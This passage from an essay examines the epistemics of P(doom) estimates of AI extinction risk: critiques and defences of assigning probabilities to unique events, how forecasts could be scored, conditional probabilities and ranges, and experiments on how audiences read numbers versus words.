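The objection about past cases is weaker than it first looks, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede when they call it a matter of degree. Every one-off event belongs to many classes. The Cosmos Institute cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that this is a problem for every interpretation of probability. Political forecasters try several classes and learn over the years which ones work well. For AI extinction, people also have many classes to choose from, as the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project showed, but they have no way to learn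 which is right.

Later results have also weakened one of Narayanan and Kapoor's points. They advised readers who wanted a number to prefer forecasting experts to AI experts, since earlier research had found that specialists forecast worse. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists forecast AI progress better, though they weren't better overall. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that success in forecasting AI milestones is good evidence of skill at forecasting more of them.

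Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that estimates of AI risk are probably too high. Like Sempere, they point to who chooses to work on the subject, and they add that in some circles a high P(doom) signals commitment. In a footnote, they mention that there are also reasons why forecasters might go too low, but they leave those aside because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

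### Scott Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander had defended such probabilities earlier, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. ("Non-frequentist" means that the figure doesn't come from counting repeated trials.) His first argument is that percentages communicate more precisely than words. Suppose a team of engineers concludes that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency might plan differently for each. A percentage scale lets the team choose from a hundred options instead of just "likely" and "unlikely".

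Alexander then denies that a probability has to show how much the person giving it knows. Someone who knows a coin is fair should give heads 50%, and so should someone who knows only that a coin is biased in an unknown direction. The first person knows far more, but Alexander doesn't see the identical answers as a defect. A professor of religion and a teenager can both say "I'm not sure" whether God exists, and anyone who wants to know how hard each has thought about it can ask.

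He also rejects the complaint that people use probabilities in place of reasoning. He compares citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate of the risk of catastrophe to mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming. The listener learns that a well-informed person has found some arguments convincing, and where to look for them, even though the remark isn't itself an argument.

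Alexander's most practical argument concerns Samotsvety, the forecasting group Nuño Sempere belongs to. If its members give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader will do better over time using 17% than 38%. Alexander sees no reason to deny that a number that is useful in this way is the chance of the event.

The Samotsvety example is persuasive about impeachments because the group has a record on similar questions. Alexander admits that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but he doesn't show that someone trading on AI risk would do better with one person's number than another's. His comparison with climatologists is also weaker than he suggests. Climatologists largely agree, while AI researchers' figures run from near 0% to over 99%, so a listener who defers to Bengio needs a reason to choose him over LeCun.

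He also says that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that our answers differ from 50% only because we know things. But that starting point depends on how one divides the possibilities. Someone who lists "extinction", "survival under AI control" and "survival under human control" and gives them equal probability will start at 33%.

Still, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they "largely agree" with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. But Alexander is thinking of a listener who can ask how much work went into the number, while Narayanan and Kapoor are thinking of a legislator who can't ask. In a reply to them, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues that policymakers can use probabilities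 alongside scenarios and other qualitative work, and also makes Karnofsky's point about keeping track of who has been right.

### What survival would tell us

Checking forecasts against outcomes doesn't work for the question of whether AI will kill everyone. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance that this happens by the end of 2036, and another gives 10%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of the second person, but nobody will be alive to use that evidence. If people are still here in 2037, the first person gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%, so the likelihood ratio is 1.1 in favour of the first. An observer who started out undecided between them should now be 52% confident in the first person's forecast. Checking every year doesn't help, because the ratios for the ten years multiply to the same 1.1.

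Small ratios multiply into large ones over many independent questions. If the same two people had given chances of 1% and 10%, respectively, to each of 32 unrelated disasters and none of them happened, the ratio would be about 20 to 1 in favor of the first person. Forecasts of human extinction can't be compared this way because there is only one human species.

Survival tests very high estimates of P(doom) much better than lower ones. If one person put the chance of doom by 2036 at 95% and another put it at 50%, survival past that date would favour the second estimate by 10 to 1 (0.50 to 0.05). The Cosmos Institute claims that no observation could settle a disagreement between someone at 95% and someone at 50%, which is true of people who never give a date.

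Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers, even on questions that do resolve. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. By their calculation, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score.

That figure depends on their assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions outweigh the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 800 would be enough. That is still more than the Good Judgment Project asked in four years on all subjects, but researchers could assemble such a set. It would show who exaggerates rare dangers in general.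 That would be useful to know about people who forecast AI risk, although it wouldn't test their knowledge of AI.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proves that choosing by expected value produces the best total when probabilities match how often events happen within each group of events that a person cares about equally. For example, if a woman takes 100 gambles, each with a 10% chance of costing her £1,000, and ten go wrong, she loses the £10,000 she expected, even though she couldn't have said which ten. Extinction is the only event in its group. It will either happen or not, so only a probability of 0% or 100% could match. A belief of 10% may still be reasonable, but it lacks the usual assurance that acting on it will lead to good results.

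*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes an attempt, involving Tetlock, to get round the difficulty of scoring forecasts of doom. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can score the forecasts of smaller disasters against what happens. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

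Estimating the risk of large AI disasters from small ones resembles astronomers' reasoning from small asteroids to large ones, but it works only if small and large AI disasters have related causes. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal doubts that a trend in deaths caused by AI would be very informative. There have been too few deaths to fit a trend line, and they involve today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

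### Two numbers instead of one

Many people who use P(doom) know it is crude but think it quickly shows where someone stands. It separates people who put the risk near 0.1% from people who put it anywhere between 10% and 90%, and the two groups tend to want different policies. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball on the podcast *Doom Debates*, Tegmark gave a figure above 90% and Ball gave one below 0.1%, so listeners could easily see why they disagreed about regulation.

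P(doom) is much less informative when two people are both worried. Suppose Ana thinks the risk is 40% if AI companies keep racing and 5% if governments agree to slow them down, and she puts the chance of an agreement at 50%. Her P(doom) is 22.5%. Ben thinks the risk is 22.5% whatever governments do. They report the same P(doom), but only Ana has reason to campaign for the agreement.

A low number can mislead in the same way. Some people give one because they expect governments to take the danger seriously and act in time. If listeners relax on hearing it, they make the forecast wrong. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that this problem doesn't arise with asteroids, because everyone can agree to estimate the risk assuming nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies work on making their systems controllable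 anyway because customers want products that follow instructions.

Asking for two conditional probabilities, one with the policy and one without, would show how Ana and Ben differ. It would also be more useful for deciding whether to adopt the policy. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who agreed in 2026 to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, gives an example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

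His calculation doesn't include a P(doom), and he says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk. It needs only the size of the reduction, which can be stated in percentage points or as a fraction of the risk. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 8.2 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, while cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth saves an expected 820,000. The reduction is also at least as hard to estimate as the risk, since nobody has a track record of estimating how much a research institute lowers the chance of extinction.

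### Ranges and imprecise probabilities

Someone who finds 10% too precise but "unknown" too vague can give a range. Philosophers and statisticians call the formal version an imprecise probability. The person holds a set of probabilities, say everything from 1% to 20%, and applies Bayes' rule to each. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes that range to roughly 3% to 43%.

Giving a range is more honest about how little the evidence settles, and it lets an audience distinguish a well-supported 10% from a guess. But the evidence in that example didn't narrow the disagreement within the range. The odds at the top were about 25 times the odds at the bottom both before and after the update.

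Ranges also leave some decisions open. If a safety measure is worth adopting only when the risk is above 5%, someone who estimates the risk at 10% should support it, but someone who estimates it at 1–20% needs a further rule. If the rule is to plan for the worst figure in the range, they will act like someone whose estimate is 20%, and anyone who raises the top of the range can determine the policy. If the rule allows either choice, the range hasn't helped them decide.

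Probability ranges are hard to score. Someone who always says "0% to 100%" is never wrong, and analysts in the calibration course could likewise improve their scores by widening every range. With the Brier score, forecasters who give a single probability get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in *Forecasting with imprecise probabilities* (2012) that no single-number score can do the same for ranges.

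Few people who give a range in public explain what it means. Amodei's 10–25% might be an imprecise probability, or it might reflect changes of mind between interviews. He might also have a definite average in mind and be unsure how far further evidence would move it. Alexander thinks that last kind of uncertainty, a probability about a probability, is mostly unnecessary. He has a point for a single bet, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should bet exactly like someone who is settled on 10%. But if they can learn more before they act, the first person would pay for research that might reveal which figure is right.

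Bates, in the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, takes the opposite view from Alexander. He gives a best estimate of about 1.6% but would rather show the whole spread of possible risks, because he thinks "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He reports that the risk is more likely than not to be under 3%, but such statements can mislead too. If there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 25%, the risk is probably low, but the average is 10.6%, which is the figure that matters to someone who has to act now.

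Governments can sometimes set policy without choosing a figure for P(doom). The Cosmos Institute points out that they prepare for pandemics without agreeing on a probability for the next one. It recommends funding a mix of approaches, starting with cheap, reversible measures and adopting stronger ones if observable harm passes set thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour policies that would help across a range of risks. This works for cheap steps such as reporting requirements. It doesn't settle whether to halt AI development, because refusing to halt would be reckless if P(doom) were 50%, while halting would be hard to defend if it were 0.01%.

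### How audiences respond to numbers

Critics of P(doom) also argue that people take a risk more seriously when it is stated as a number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, writes that most non-technical people, including journalists, will take "10%" from Anthropic's alignment lead as an expert estimate backed by evidence. Shendruk calls the number "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks the percent sign gives it authority. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people have a strong bias towards treating quantified risks as more valid. None of these critics tested the claim, but psychologists have run experiments on related questions.

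In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson tested whether meaningless mathematics makes research seem better. He gave 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. To one abstract he added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. People tended to rate the research with the added equation more highly, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

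That result supports the critics, and suggests that people who trade P(doom) estimates among themselves may be the least likely to notice the effect on others. But the experiment was small, and an equation in an abstract differs from a percentage in a news story. A 2016 paper similarly reported that trivial graphs and formulas made claims about a drug more persuasive, but when Dragicevic and Jansen repeated the test with graphs four times in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), the version with a graph was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so.

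*Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people take a precise estimate as a sign that the speaker is confident. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found that people trust an estimate more when it is given in finer units, such as days instead of a year, unless they have reason to doubt the speaker. Most P(doom) figures are round, so these findings suggest that Hubinger's "more than 10%" should sound less confident than 11.3% would. The experiments compared one number with another, so they don't show whether a round number sounds more authoritative than a phrase like "a serious risk".

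The most relevant experiment comes from national security, where officials have long worried that numerical probabilities would give decision-makers false confidence. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions about risky actions and described the chances in either numbers or words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more interested in gathering information.

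Numbers made this audience more careful. It isn't obvious what being careful would mean for AI, because people disagree about whether it is riskier to restrict AI or to let it continue. The participants also made such judgments for a living, while people mostly encounter P(doom) in headlines.

In the same study, some participants had to estimate probabilities themselves. Stating their estimates as numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. This is some evidence against the view that giving numbers disciplines thinking, and it suggests that a numerical probability may affect the person who gives it more than those who read it. Friedman and his co-authors suggested that training might correct the problem, and feedback on calibration does reduce overconfidence on the kinds of question that people practise.

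If audiences do over-trust single numbers, adding a range may help without much loss of trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that adding a numerical range to figures on subjects such as unemployment reduced readers' trust only slightly. Saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. Those figures were estimates of present facts, which a statistics office can measure, so readers might respond differently to a range around a guess about extinction.

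One set of experiments did use AI risk. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against Shendruk and Harford's complaint that talk of doom draws attention away from other dangers. But the experiments didn't compare risks stated as numbers with risks stated in words.

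No published experiment appears to have tested whether stating AI risk as a number, rather than in words, changes how much evidence people think the speaker has, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could show one group Hubinger's sentence as he wrote it and another group a version with "a real chance" in place of the figure, then ask both how much evidence they think he has. A third group could see the figure alongside Hinton's remark about wild guesses.

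### What people hear in "likely"

Even if numbers impress people too much, expressing probabilities in words also has serious faults. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He was alarmed to learn that a State Department official had understood the odds to be much lower. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

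Defining probability words in advance does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a table in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that people in 24 countries read the panel's terms as much less extreme than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word in each sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

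Words for probability can also imply advice that a number doesn't. Teigen and Brun (1999) asked people whether a patient should try a treatment. Most said yes when there was "some possibility" that it would help, and most said no when it was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean about the same probability. A speaker who calls an AI catastrophe "possible" and one who calls it "doubtful" may likewise agree on the risk but lead listeners toward opposite conclusions.

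Numbers don't remove every misunderstanding. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would have reserved the label for someone whose P(doom) was about a thousand times lower. They take this as evidence that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But they could see how far they disagreed with Khan only because she had given a figure. If she had said she was "fairly optimistic", they might have assumed she agreed with them.

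Verbal forecasts also can't be scored until somebody turns them into numbers, and rounding forecasts to a few broad categories makes them less accurate. For a public warning, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the bluntness of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, though they reject its substance. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both have sincerely signed it, and no later event would show which of them had judged the risk better.
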